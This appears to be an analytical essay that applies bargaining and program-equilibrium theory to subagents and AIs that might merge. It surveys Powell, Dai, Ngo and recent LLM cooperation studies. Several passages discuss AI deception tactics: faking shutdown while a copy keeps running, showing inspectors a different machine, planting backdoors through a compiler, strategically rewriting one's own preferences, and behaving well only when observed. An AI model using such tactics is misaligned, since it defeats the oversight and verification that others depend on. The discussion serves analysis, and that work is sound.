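Party 1 is weak now but will be stronger next period. To stop party 2 from fighting while it has the advantage, party 1 has to offer it at least M2(t). Party 1 can give up the whole of today's pie, which is worth 1. From next period on, however, party 1 can secure M1(t+1) by fighting and won't accept less, so it can't credibly leave party 2 more than B − M1(t+1). Discounted to today, the best credible offer is 1 + δ[B − M1(t+1)]. The deal fails if

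M2(t) > 1 + δ[B − M1(t+1)].

Today's pie plus the discounted value of all later pies is the whole stream, so 1 + δB = B. Substituting this and subtracting M1(t) from both sides gives Powell's condition:

δM1(t+1) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)].

The left side is how much party 1's power grows in one period. The right side is the surplus, the amount the parties save by not fighting. If party 1's power grows by more than the surplus, bargaining breaks down even though both parties know everything relevant and would prefer peace.

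Let δ be 0.9, so B is 10, and let fighting destroy a fifth of the value. Party 1 has a 0.3 chance of winning now, so it can secure 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 = 2.4, and party 2 can secure 5.6. The table compares a large rise in party 1's chance of winning with a smaller one.

| | Chance rises to 0.8 | Chance rises to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| What party 1 can secure next period, M1(t+1) | 6.4 | 4 |
| Most it can credibly offer party 2 today | 1 + 0.9 × 3.6 = 4.24 | 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 |
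| What party 2 can secure by fighting today, M2(t) | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Shift in power, δM1(t+1) − M1(t) | 3.36 | 1.2 |
| Surplus from not fighting | 2 | 2 |
| Result | The deal fails | The deal can hold |

In the first case, both parties would do better under an agreement worth 6.6 to party 2 and 3.4 to party 1 than by fighting. But party 1 would break it next period, when it could get 6.4 by force. With these numbers, the deal becomes impossible once party 1's chance of winning rises above about 0.61.

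The 6.4 in the second column is the most party 2 can get from the deal. It gets that much only if it can hold party 1 to what party 1 could get by fighting from then on, as it can in Powell's example of preventive war, where party 2 makes all the offers. If party 1 makes take-it-or-leave-it offers once it is stronger, it only has to match what party 2 could get by fighting at even odds, which is 4. Party 2 then expects 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 from the deal and prefers to fight. Under these terms, even a rise in party 1's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.37 would make party 2 fight. This case is probably the better guide for a subagent about to lose its veto, since whoever controls the agent afterwards is likely to set the terms.

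A slower change in power can also prevent a fight. In the earlier case where party 2 makes the offers, if party 1's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.8 in four equal steps, party 2 can take four whole pies before party 1 reaches full strength. Those pies are worth 3.44 today, and party 1 can credibly promise another 2.36 from later pies, so party 2 accepts the total of 5.80. If the rise takes three steps, the total is only 5.33, and party 2 fights.

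Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, states the condition more generally, with M as the payoff a party can guarantee itself whatever the other does, whether or not by fighting. He points out that the condition can never hold in a repeated game that stays the same. If M1 is no higher next period than now, the left side can't be positive, while the right side can't be negative. Two subagents that keep their vetoes and face the same kinds of offers every round are in this stable position, but merging shifts their power.

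### Applying the condition to subagents

For subagents, B is everything the agent could achieve for them if they stopped obstructing each other. M1 and M2 are what each subagent could secure by blocking plans or diverting shared effort, *p* is its chance of getting its way in such a struggle, and *d* is the share of the value that the struggle wastes. The discount factor measures how much the subagents care about later periods. A period is the time it takes for control to change hands, so if control changes hands in a moment, the "whole of today's pie" is almost nothing.

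Several of these translations are loose. Powell's parties can divide a pie in any proportion, and a slice is worth the same to both, but John and David have no such common unit, and some divisions of the gains may not correspond to any pizza. A fight in Powell's model also settles the dispute permanently, while a deadlocked committee can return to the same question the next day.

The biggest difference is what causes the shift in power. In the worked example, party 1 grows stronger whatever party 2 does, so party 2 must either fight now or grow weaker. A merger shifts power only if the parties agree to it, and a subagent that refuses can carry on as before. If deadlock wastes a tenth of each pie, and party 2 gets 6 of the remaining 9, it will refuse any merger that it can't trust to give it at least 6, which is more than the 5.6 it could get by fighting. So a subagent may be harder to win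 over than a state facing decline, but its refusal does less damage, because the two sides forgo the gain from merging but don't go to war.

Powell also considers deals that themselves shift power, which are closer to a merger. His examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in the 1967 war, where whoever held the territory would be stronger in the next dispute. In a model by James Fearon that Powell describes, the states never fight if small concessions change the odds of winning only slightly. One side keeps demanding a little more, and each demand leaves the other just indifferent between yielding and fighting.

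Fighting can break out when a single concession makes the odds of winning jump, as giving up a mountain pass might. In Powell's version, where war destroys a fixed fraction *d* of the value, only a jump of at least *d*/(1 − *d*) is sure to cause a war between patient states. If war destroys a fifth of the value, this threshold is a quarter.

Subagents might therefore do better to merge gradually, giving up their vetoes over minor matters first. But some vetoes can't be given up gradually. A veto over changes to the agent's decision rule is probably one of them, because a subagent that loses it can lose everything else soon after. Also, in Fearon's model, the side that yields never does better than it would have done by fighting, because the other side gets all the gains from peace. A subagent that foresees this has little reason to make even the first small concession if it can keep the status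 quo by refusing.

Powell also has a model of a state with factions, which resembles an agent with parts even more closely. In one example of it, state 1 would win a war with probability 0.6, and war destroys a fifth of the disputed territory's value. A unified state 1 would accept any share above 0.48, and state 2 would concede up to 0.68, so they should settle. But state 1 has two factions, and whichever governs keeps 80% of what the state has, while the other gets the rest. The governing faction has an even chance of staying in office after a settlement, but is certain to stay if it fights and wins. A settlement that gives the state a share *x* is then worth 0.5*x* to this faction, and war is worth 0.384. The faction therefore won't settle for less than about 0.77. State 2 won't concede that much, so the states go to war.

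The opposition would promise the governing faction a bigger share in exchange for peace, but could break that promise once in office. An agent made of subagents might likewise turn down a good deal with an outsider because the deal would weaken the subagent that has to approve it.

It is unclear how often this mechanism causes real conflicts. Civil wars offer some indirect evidence. Of the 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. After years of fighting, each side should have a good idea of the other's strength, so hidden information doesn't explain long wars well. Fearon argues instead that rebels fight while the government is temporarily weak because they don't expect it to honour a settlement once it recovers. Yet Powell thinks that economic growth usually shifts military power too slowly to cause wars between states in this way. He finds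 the most direct evidence in legislatures, where a party can lose its majority in a single election. A merger that removes a subagent's veto all at once is more like losing an election than like slow economic decline.

### Paying the loser in advance

If party 2 can't trust later payments, party 1 could pay more at the start. When party 1's chance of winning is about to rise to 0.8, its best credible offer falls 1.36 short of what party 2 would accept. Party 1 could cover the gap if it had savings from elsewhere. Peace is worth 5.76 to party 1 even if it gives up all of today's pie, and fighting is worth 2.4, so it would spend up to 3.36 of those savings. Any extra payment between 1.36 and 3.36 would leave both parties better off.

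Without such savings, the payment can't exceed one period's output. Powell finds this limit in Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's model of coups. In an economic crisis, when the rich would lose little by staging a coup, the poor majority would like to buy them off with low taxes. But taxes can't fall below zero, and one year without taxes isn't enough to prevent a coup. The poor would have to keep taxes low for years, and the rich know that the threat of a coup will fade when normal times return, so they stage one during the crisis.

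Borrowing might relax the limit, but only if someone will lend. Suppose one partner in a couple will earn while the other gives up a career to raise children. The earner could compensate the other upfront, but may not have the money yet and may be unable to borrow against future wages. A promise to pay later is worth less if the earner can leave.

A payment is also of little use to the loser if the winner can take it back, as in Dai's example of the conquered country. *Uncommitted Couples* (2002) examines a comparable problem in marriage. It models spouses who can't commit not to renegotiate their decisions later, and compares rules for dividing assets on divorce. Broadly, common-law rules let each spouse keep what is in his or her own name, while community property belongs to both. In a simple version of the model, a simplified common-law regime leads to a fully efficient outcome, while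 a community-property regime probably does not. This fits the idea that separate ownership can protect someone who makes a sacrifice early in a marriage, though the result depends on the model's simplifications.

Subagents rarely own anything separately. A person's bank account belongs to the whole person, so the part that wants to finish the thesis can't use it to keep money from the part that wants to sleep. A subagent can be certain of keeping only what it has already enjoyed. The part that wants sleep could have a fortnight's rest before work starts, and nothing later could undo it. But nobody can sleep enough in June to last through the following winter, so compensating a subagent in advance runs into the same kind of limit as in the coup model.

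A subagent that cares about the distant future would not be satisfied by anything it could enjoy now. If part of a person wants to leave money to a grandchild, the person could put the money in an irrevocable trust, but that payment would be secure only because trustees and courts protect it.

Paying early also puts the payer at risk. Acemoglu considers rulers who may lose power to a rival at any time. They prefer early payments because they may not be around to collect later ones. Citizens dislike early payments because they would have to pay again if a new ruler took over. With complete contracts, these effects cancel out and the parties still reach an efficient deal. Subagents that can't write such contracts might hesitate to make early concessions to a subagent that another with similar demands could soon replace.

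### Locking the weights

The parties could instead write the payment into the merged utility function by giving party 2's utility enough weight. In the worked example, both would accept a merger that secured 6.6 for party 2 and 3.4 for party 1. Party 1 would then have no chance to demand 6.4 next period. The merged agent normally wouldn't want to change its weights either, because the change would usually make things worse by its present utility function. Acemoglu's result that one side's commitment is enough also supports this.

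This is a good answer to Ngo's objection, provided that the weights are really locked and party 2 can check this before giving up its veto. If party 1 gets control before the weights are locked, or some part of the agent can still rewrite them, party 2 has to rely on party 1's promise, which is what it was trying to avoid.

A weaker party that expects to lose power soon may give up some of its policy's value to protect the rest. Rui de Figueiredo modelled this with two political parties, each of which can overturn the other's policy when in office. In a numerical version, party A governs one year in five. A party gets 1 in a year when only its own policy is in force and 0.7 when both policies are. If they always overturn each other's policies, A averages 0.2 a year and B averages 0.8. B therefore won't agree to leave both policies in place, and A governs too rarely to punish it. A can instead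 protect its policy while in office, for instance by creating an agency that is hard to abolish. Even if this reduces the policy's value by a tenth, A gets at least 0.63 a year.

De Figueiredo's evidence from American states supports the prediction. Fiscal conservatives were more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out single items of spending, when their hold on the legislature was weak. By analogy, a subagent that is briefly in control may prefer entrenching its favourite policy to trusting a merger, even if that policy serves the whole agent badly.

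Fixed weights don't guarantee what each subagent receives. Suppose two subagents merge with equal weights and have ten units of effort, each worth 1 to whichever subagent it serves. An opportunity then doubles the value of effort spent on the first subagent's goals. The merged agent spends all ten units there, and the second subagent gets nothing, although nobody has broken the agreement. If they had stayed separate, with five units each, the second would have received 5.

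If each subagent was equally likely to be the lucky one, both should have wanted the merger anyway, because each would expect 10 from it (an even chance of 20) and only 7.5 from staying divided. But a subagent that puts its chance of being the lucky one below one in three should refuse, because it expects less from merging than from staying divided. Subagents that can't foresee what opportunities will arise may find these odds hard to judge.

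A subagent worried about either danger could ask to keep a veto over some later decisions. There are political precedents for making promises credible by sharing power. Acemoglu cites Douglass North and Barry Weingast's argument that the role Parliament acquired in seventeenth-century England committed the Crown to low future taxes. Parliament could hold the Crown to that promise because Parliament kept its own power. A subagent that keeps a veto over changes to the weights would have similar protection, but it would remain a separate party, able to block changes that the rest of the agent wants.

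## Whether a subagent can be trusted once it has agreed

A subagent can safely give up its veto only if it can check that the merged agent will keep to the terms. Suppose John and David agree to merge with equal weights. David may have exaggerated his love of anchovy, so that equal weights favour him. The agent they build may not maximise the function they agreed on. Or David may keep back some money and buy anchovy whatever the merged agent decides. John has to check for each of these problems separately, because he can't learn from the merged agent's code whether David exaggerated or kept money back.

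### Building a successor together

Companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side has private information. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the owners then have to keep managers and staff working towards the owners' goals for as long as the company lasts. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, argued that AI systems could merge without this continuing problem. Two of them could build a third system that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, and give it everything they know and own. They would need to check the new system only once, while building it. Dai thought this much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running, and concluded that a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

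Dai later described a way to do this, based on Tim Freeman's method for one AI, A, to prove to another, B, that it runs a particular program. In Freeman's method, A and B both watch a new machine being built, so both can see that it runs that program. A then gives the machine all its resources and shuts down. In Dai's version, which merges the two AIs, A and B first bargain until they agree on a decision procedure. They build a machine that follows it, each watching for tampering by the other. Then both give the machine all their resources and shut down.

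A new machine is easier to trust than an old one if both parties have watched it from the start, because nobody has had a chance to rig it. *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, an online discussion of the practical difficulties, includes the idea of attaching a debugger to the other AI's processor and reading out its memory. But an AI that expects to be inspected can prepare for it, perhaps by presenting one computer while it runs on another.

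They do have to watch everything that goes into it. A compiler is the program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The computer scientist Ken Thompson pointed out that someone can rig a compiler to insert malicious code into whatever it compiles, including new versions of itself. The source code then looks clean however carefully anyone reads it, so if A supplied the compiler, B learns little from reading the source code.

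Once the machine exists, either party might be tempted to let the other hand over its resources and then keep its own. Dai's answer was to program the machine to carry out the deal only if both have handed over their resources. If only A has, the machine acts just as A would have acted alone, and likewise for B. Suppose each would get 2 alone and 3 under the merger. If A goes first, it still gets 2 even if B never follows, and B has a reason to follow because it would then get 3 instead of 2. This would solve the problem John faced when he had to give up his veto before David did.

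A commenter replied that somebody still has to observe that the handover has really happened and can't be reversed, which requires trusting everyone with some allegiance to A or B. An army loyal to A might not take orders from the machine. Some resources, such as privileges granted by outsiders, are also hard to transfer gradually. Dai accepted that the proposal assumes the necessary technology exists.

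### Keeping something back

The safeguard works if B hands over everything or nothing, but B might do better by handing over most of what it has. Suppose A and B each have ten units of effort. A unit produces 1 when used alone and 1.5 when pooled, and the machine splits the pool's output evenly. If both hand over everything, the pool produces 30 and each gets 15. If B secretly keeps two units, the pool produces 27 and each gets 13.5, but B makes another 2 on its own and ends up with 15.5.

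B gains 1 from each unit it keeps and loses 0.75. It would have no reason to cheat if pooling more than doubled what a unit produces. With ten equal partners, pooling would have to increase output more than tenfold, because each partner gets back only a tenth of what its own unit adds. So the temptation to keep something back grows with the number of parties, as does the temptation to hold out.

Software may make this kind of cheating easy. In a discussion of Dai's views, a critic pointed out that people have bodies, which makes it hard for them to hide from punishment, while code can copy itself anywhere. An AI could shut down in front of witnesses and leave a copy of itself running somewhere else.

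### The last two groups

Some minds may be able to change themselves but not merge. Dai suggested that a group of them could agree to each adopt the same combined utility function, with a trusted third party verifying that everyone has done so. Such groups could then combine into larger ones in the same way. But when only two groups remain, no mind is left outside them to act as the third party, so the process might stop just before all the minds share one utility function.

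Joint construction seems to avoid this puzzle, because the two parties monitor the work themselves. But it doesn't fully replace a referee. If A claims to have seen B tamper with the machine and B denies it, no third party can settle the dispute, and the most either can do is refuse to hand over its resources.

An agent with only two subagents starts out in the position of the last two groups, but it may be able to find a third party outside itself. Someone torn between finishing a thesis and sleeping can ask a friend to check on both, and an AI system's designer could check on the system's parts.

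### Becoming a tougher bargainer

Ngo objected that joint construction solves the trust problem only if the parties' code contains explicit utility functions, which they can read and combine. If A is a neural network that nobody can interpret, B can confirm that the new machine contains an exact copy of it and still not know what it will do.

Dai had already answered a similar objection, arguing that AIs wouldn't need to write their utility functions as formulas. They could isolate the parts of their networks that encode those functions and build a system that optimises a weighted average of those parts' outputs. However, they would probably have to look inside the parts to settle the weights. Dai expected AIs that could separate out their utility functions to win against those that couldn't, because they could merge with each other.

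Ngo came to the related view that mergers are limited mainly by how legible the parties' goals are. Companies can merge partly because maximising shareholder value is close to an explicit goal. Royal marriages could unite countries, as in Spain, because they replaced the messy interests of a whole country with the simpler interests of its rulers.

Even a perfectly legible utility function may not be the one a party started with. In Ngo's example, A tells B that A should get more cake because it gets very angry without cake. If this is a lie, A can use joint construction to replace itself with an agent that really does get angry, and so "prove" that it was telling the truth all along.

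In the pizza contract, David can gain by changing his own preferences before John makes an offer. Suppose John can inspect David's preferences and then makes one final offer. As before, John will ask David to lift his veto with probability one half, which leaves David with 2, no better off than without a contract. If David first changes himself so that pepperoni is worth only 1.4 to him, John will ask for a probability of five sixteenths instead. David then gets 2.075, judged by his original tastes, and John gets 1.65 instead of 1.8.

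If David had merely claimed to like pepperoni less, John might not have believed him. The trick works because John can verify that the preference is real, so he has to take it seriously. The drawback for David is that he now likes pepperoni less and will act accordingly. A party that changes itself too much will end up bargaining hard for something it didn't originally want. Small changes are more likely to be worthwhile, but they are probably the hardest to detect.

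Dai granted that a merger therefore can't rely on the utility functions the parties report, or even on those they correctly observe. The parties would have to agree on a way to discover each other's real utility functions, perhaps from records of how each AI was trained. Dai thought a superintelligent AI could probably make a good guess by using what it knew of the other's history and running simulations.

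Ngo doubted this. When an AI faces an equally intelligent AI, its efforts to detect deception have to overcome equal efforts to deceive it. It could look at how the other AI behaved when it was less capable, but it is hard to tell whether an AI or a person has sincerely changed or just become better at hiding their goals. Ngo added that parties who could discover each other's real goals wouldn't need joint construction, but this claim goes too far. If John knew David's true tastes, he would know what terms to ask for, but he would still want to watch the merged agent being built. Ngo's main doubt still stands, because nobody knows whether detection or deception will improve faster.

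A later comment in the same discussion suggested a way round the contest. AIs might become able to reveal their internals verifiably, on condition that the other side did so at the same time. Skill at deception would then matter less, because AIs that could credibly give it up would get better deals. The comment compared this to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly left some of each other's spies alone. If a flock of geese set off one side's radar, its spies on the other side could report that no attack was coming.

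Mutual disclosure would expose a lie, but it would reveal that a party had already changed itself only if it also covered the party's past. Showing a rival one's code is also dangerous. Another commenter suggested that each side could send a program to negotiate for it in a sealed environment that reveals only the result. Software companies have a similar problem when a customer wants to verify a supplier's code and the supplier wants to keep it secret. Researchers have proposed a server that both parties control, where the customer can run its checks without seeing the code.

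### Parts that share a body

The arguments between Ngo and Dai mostly concern whole AIs. Parts of one agent can probably judge each other's honesty more easily, because, as Ngo notes, they have access to many of the same facts and experiences. If the part of a person that wants sleep says it needs only one early night, the rest of the person can remember that it said the same thing every day last week. Dai's appeal to history is stronger between subagents than between strangers, although a part that can influence what the agent notices or remembers might tamper with the evidence. It also looks harder for a part to change itself strategically if the others would notice.

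Joint construction suits subagents much less well, since they rarely have separate resources to hand over and have nowhere outside the person to build a successor. Whatever carries out the change is already part of the person, and one subagent may influence it more than the other.

Shutting down a subagent is also a problem if, as one of Ngo's readers suggested, subagents overlap. If one consists of components C, D and E and another of C, E and F, shutting down the first would remove two thirds of the second. A person's resolution to put a thesis first also doesn't remove the part of them that wants sleep.

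A subagent that has agreed to merge can still hold back some of its power. For example, it may give up its say over the weekly schedule but keep its ability to make the person drowsy at nine in the evening. A merger that removed its formal veto but left it this ability would be formal, not real.

### Programs that read each other's code

Subagents that can't create a joint successor might still bind themselves by conditional promises, with each committing to cooperate if the other has made a matching commitment. Moshe Tennenholtz formalized this idea in 2004. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that takes the other player's program as input and chooses an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same.

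The pizza deal with two kinds of trade was a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose John and David each submit the same program, which lifts its player's veto if the other program is identical and otherwise keeps it. Both programs lift the veto, so John averages 2 and David 2.5. If David submits anything else, John's program keeps its veto and David gets at most 2. If John submits anything else, he gets at most 1.5. Neither has a reason to switch, so the deal holds even if they play only once.

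Dai conjectured that AIs can achieve the same things by reading each other's code as by merging. Two readers then proved this for a simple formal version, in which players merge by each naming a joint plan and a fallback in case the plans don't match. Either method can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it can secure alone. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes this as a folk theorem for program games, meaning that a single round can support outcomes that normally require repeated play.

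Conditional programs can enforce several different deals between John and David, but they don't help the two men choose one. Programs under which John always lifts his veto and David lifts his half the time are also an equilibrium, if each program keeps the veto in place against any program other than the agreed one. That deal gives John 1.5 and David 2.75. Reversing the roles gives John 2.25 and David 2.

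Identical code is also a fragile test. If David's program has one extra space, John's program won't recognise it. A program can check the other's code for anything. AXRP's podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) gives the deliberately pointless example of a program that cooperates if the fifth character of the other program is an "a".

A more robust program would examine what the other program does. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies one such program, DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Nobody can exploit DupocBot, because the proof system proves only true statements. But when two copies meet, they seem to be stuck, since each will cooperate only if it can first prove that the other will.

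Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves the circularity. If a proof system can prove that a statement is true whenever it has a proof, then it can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both copies cooperate. If it had a short enough proof, both copies would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By the theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, and if the maximum proof length is large enough, both copies find it and cooperate.

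A program that seems more generous can do worse. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect, while DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when the two meet, CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns either program into the other, so by symmetry they must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. CupodBot is exploited because, despite its leniency, DupocBot finds no proof that it will cooperate.

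All this assumes that each program sees the version of the other that will actually run. Duclaux and colleagues also consider players who can secretly change what their programs do. If both players can always switch to a program that takes whatever action they want and that the other can't tell apart from the original, the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are those of the ordinary game. In the pizza deal, both men would keep their vetoes. Testing a program helps only if the program can't distinguish the test from a real run. Likewise, if a subagent can tell when the others are paying attention, its good behaviour at those times doesn't show how it will behave otherwise.

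### Tests with language models

Until recently, programs could rarely analyze each other successfully in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs could read their opponents' source code, but the top three didn't use it and played at random. Proofs have worked only for programs written in a special logical language, and programs that simulate each other can loop forever.

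Language models are better at reading code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% after they scrambled every name.

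At that accuracy, conditional promises would still be worth making in the pizza deal. If each man's program misreads the other 12% of the time, John averages 1.94 by submitting a conditional cooperator, but 1.62 if he submits a program that always keeps its veto, in the hope that David's program will misread it. However, the strategies in the test weren't written to deceive, and a program written for that purpose might do better.

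Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write programs to play against each other over ten rounds of revision, with instructions to be cooperative, to be deceptive or simply to maximise their score. The deceptive programs tried feints but didn't do much better than their opponents. In simulated populations where successful types spread, either cooperative or deceptive programs could take over in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but the score-maximisers always won in a game about collecting coins on a grid. The programs also read each other's code less after the first round, as the models came to rely on what had happened in earlier rounds.

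Glass replaced code with strategies written in plain English. A language model reads both players' strategies and decides whether one player shares a sum of money or takes it all. Among nine strategies, the best was to share exactly when the other player would share back. Always sharing came second to last, and always taking came last.

In this game, a player lost about five times as much when another player misread it and wrongly refused to share as it lost by sharing once itself. Strategies could also clash even when they read each other correctly. One refused to share with anyone too generous to selfish players, and another refused to share with anyone who would take from a generous player. Both were designed to support cooperation, but each took everything from the other.

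Models cooperate more when binding agreements are available. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models always defected in one-off dilemmas. They cooperated most when they could sign contracts for payments that depended on what each did, or hand their decisions to a mediator whose plan everyone could see. Repeated play can also build trust, but it worked much less well when partners kept changing. The experiment guaranteed that contracts and mediators would work as described, so it shows that models will use an enforcer but not where subagents would get one.

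Parts of one AI may have another reason to cooperate, because they may all run on the same model. Suppose John thinks that if he lifts his veto, there is a probability *b* that David will lift his too. Lifting it then gives John 1 + *b* on average, compared with 1.5 if both keep their vetoes. John should lift it if *b* is above one half, and the same is true of David. This reasoning is controversial, because John's choice doesn't cause David's.

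Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether models reason this way by telling them how similar the other player was. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, its highest rate, but never at 100%. Some models also responded to similarity scores that were random noise, so another party might win their cooperation with a made-up number. Cooperation was harder to get with more than two players.

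The analogy to subagents is loose. Kundu and colleagues gave both players the same game, while subagents have different goals and often different roles. Two subagents that share most of their machinery may still choose differently in exactly the cases where they disagree.

### Commitments that clash

An agent that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If it takes time to verify a commitment, both may lock in the demand before either finds out that the other has done the same.

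Suppose the resource is worth 100 and a fight leaves each side with 25 on average. If only one AI locks in its demand, it gets 60 and the other gives way and takes 40. If neither does, they split the resource evenly. Locking in a demand therefore gains an AI 10 if the other doesn't lock in, and loses it 15 if the other does, so it should lock in whenever it thinks the chance of the other doing the same is below 40%. If each locks in 40% of the time, they fight 16% of the time, even though both can make perfectly reliable promises.

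Faster verification would help, because an AI that sees the other's demand in time can give way. Subagents that share a memory may have this advantage, but they would lose it if they formed their commitments separately, before they had to deal with each other. For example, a person might vow never to work on Sundays and then promise to deliver something on Monday.

The Center on Long-Term Risk favours safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. For example, the two AIs could agree that if their demands clash, they will simulate the war and accept the result. Each would then get 50 on average instead of 25, and they wouldn't have to agree on what is fair.

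But making clashes less damaging can encourage them. In the example, an AI would now gain 10 by locking in its demand, whatever the other did, so both would always do it. An AI that had expected to settle for an even split might refuse to take part if it thought the arrangement would make the other more aggressive. The Center therefore wants agents to commit to bargaining as if conflict were as damaging as before. To rely on that commitment, each would have to verify what the other would have demanded without the arrangement, which is harder than checking what it demands now.

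## Agreements that hold without an outside enforcer

John and David may not need a joint successor, or programs that read each other's code, if they expect to face the same offers again tomorrow. Each can then keep his word because he would lose the other's future cooperation if he broke it. Economists call such an agreement self-enforcing, meaning that each party stands to gain more from it in the future than he could gain by breaking it now.

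### Repeating the pizza deal

In the two-trade deal, whoever lifts his veto loses 1 immediately, but the deal is worth an average of 0.5 per round to each man. Suppose any breach ends the deal permanently. When someone offers anchovy for mushroom, John can avoid losing 1 by refusing, but he then loses 0.5 in every later round. With a discount factor of δ, those later rounds are worth 0.5 × δ/(1 − δ) today. John complies if this is at least 1, which requires δ to be at least 2/3. The same calculation applies to David when someone offers pepperoni.

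The discount factor can also stand for the chance of another round. At 2/3, the two men expect two more rounds on average, which is just enough to make up for a sacrifice of 1. The deal needs an uncertain end, though. If both men know which round is the last, neither will lift his veto in it, because nothing comes afterwards. Neither then has anything to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the deal fails from the start. A truce between the part of a person that wants to finish a thesis and the part that wants to sleep may survive the thesis deadline, because the same two parts will probably have something else to quarrel about the week after.

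Ending the deal for good would hurt both men, so after a breach they would both want to start again. If they foresee this, the threat to end the deal no longer deters a breach. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, describe a solution in which the parties restart the agreement on the terms that are worst for whoever broke it. The other party then gains too much from the punishment to want to forgive.

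A milder version is enough for John and David if δ is 0.9. If John breaks the deal, he has to accept the next anchovy offer while David keeps his veto, and then the old terms resume. When the offer arrives, complying is worth 3.5 more to John than having no deal, while refusing is worth about 2.9 more. David does better than usual while John makes amends, so he has good reason to insist on them.

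### When the odds change

If the chance that a round begins with mushroom and an offer of anchovy rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and stays there, John makes a sacrifice in seven rounds out of ten and benefits in three. He gives up 0.7 a round on average and gets back 0.6, so he loses 0.1 a round under the old terms and leaves, however patient he is. David would like John to stay, because he gains 1.1 a round on those terms.

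John and David can save the deal if John accepts anchovy only three times in seven, as decided by a draw that both can see. Each then gives up 0.3 a round and gets 0.6, for a net gain of 0.3. Because the deal is now worth less to them than it was at even odds, they need more patience to keep it.

| Chance of mushroom | How often John accepts anchovy | John's gain per round | David's gain per round | Lowest δ at which both comply |
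|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Always | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | Always | −0.1 | 1.1 | None |
| 0.7 | 3 times in 7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.77 |
| 0.7 | About 7 times in 10 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

By changing the terms, the pair stop behaving like one agent with one fixed utility function. An agent that gave John and David equal weight would score anchovy at 2 and mushroom at 1.5, so it would accept anchovy every time, and it would go on doing so after the odds had turned against John. The real pair choose differently between the same two toppings because one of them would otherwise walk out. (If David's weight is exactly one third, the two toppings tie, but then John and David still have to bargain over how often to accept anchovy.)

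They needn't split the gain evenly. If δ is 0.9, John will stay for as little as 0.11 a round, so David could concede much less and let John refuse anchovy only three times in ten. If the change in the odds is temporary, David may not have to concede anything. With the same δ, John would accept the old terms if he knew that the old odds would return after at most nine more rounds.

### Limited commitment in general

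One of the first uses of economists' general theory of such agreements was to explain wages. Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, consider a worker who dislikes risk and a firm that doesn't mind it. The market wage varies randomly, so both could gain from a steady wage. But the worker can quit when the market wage is high, and the firm can hire someone cheaper when it is low. In the best contract that neither ever wants to break, each market wage has a range of acceptable contract wages. The contract wage changes only if it falls outside the current range, and then by the smallest amount that brings it back in.

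Suppose the market wage can be 8, 11 or 14, and the matching ranges for the contract wage are 8 to 11, 9 to 13, and 12 to 14. A contract wage of 10 can stay unchanged while the market wage is 8 or 11. If the market wage reaches 14, the worker would quit at 10, so the firm raises the contract wage to 12. If the market wage then falls back to 11, the worker keeps the 12, because the firm would still rather pay it than lose the contract. The firm cuts the wage only if the market wage drops to 8, and then only to 11. Two workers who face the same market wage today can therefore earn different wages because they faced different market wages in the past.

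The ranges come from each party's participation constraint, the condition under which it prefers to stay. In Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, two people share a fixed total income, which chance divides between them in each period. A person who receives *y* and would consume *c* under the agreement stays if

u(c) + δV ≥ u(y) + δA.

Here u is the utility of consuming a given amount, V is the expected value of the agreement from the next period on, and A is the expected value of being alone from then on. The condition has to hold for both people in every period, whatever has happened before. It is hardest to meet for someone who has just been lucky, because they must give something away now in return for help later.

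Kocherlakota gives an example in which equal sharing fails. In each period, one of two people receives 1 and the other receives nothing, with equal odds. Utility is the square root of consumption, and the discount factor δ is 0.5. Equal sharing is worth 1.41 to each person, but someone who has just received 1 can get 1.5 by keeping it all and going without sharing from then on.

A smaller transfer would still hold. If the lucky person hands over 0.36 instead of 0.5, staying is worth exactly 1.5, so nobody leaves. Each person then averages 0.70 a period, compared with 0.71 under equal sharing and 0.50 alone. The lack of an enforcer therefore lowers their average only slightly, and it wouldn't lower it at all if δ were above about 0.59.

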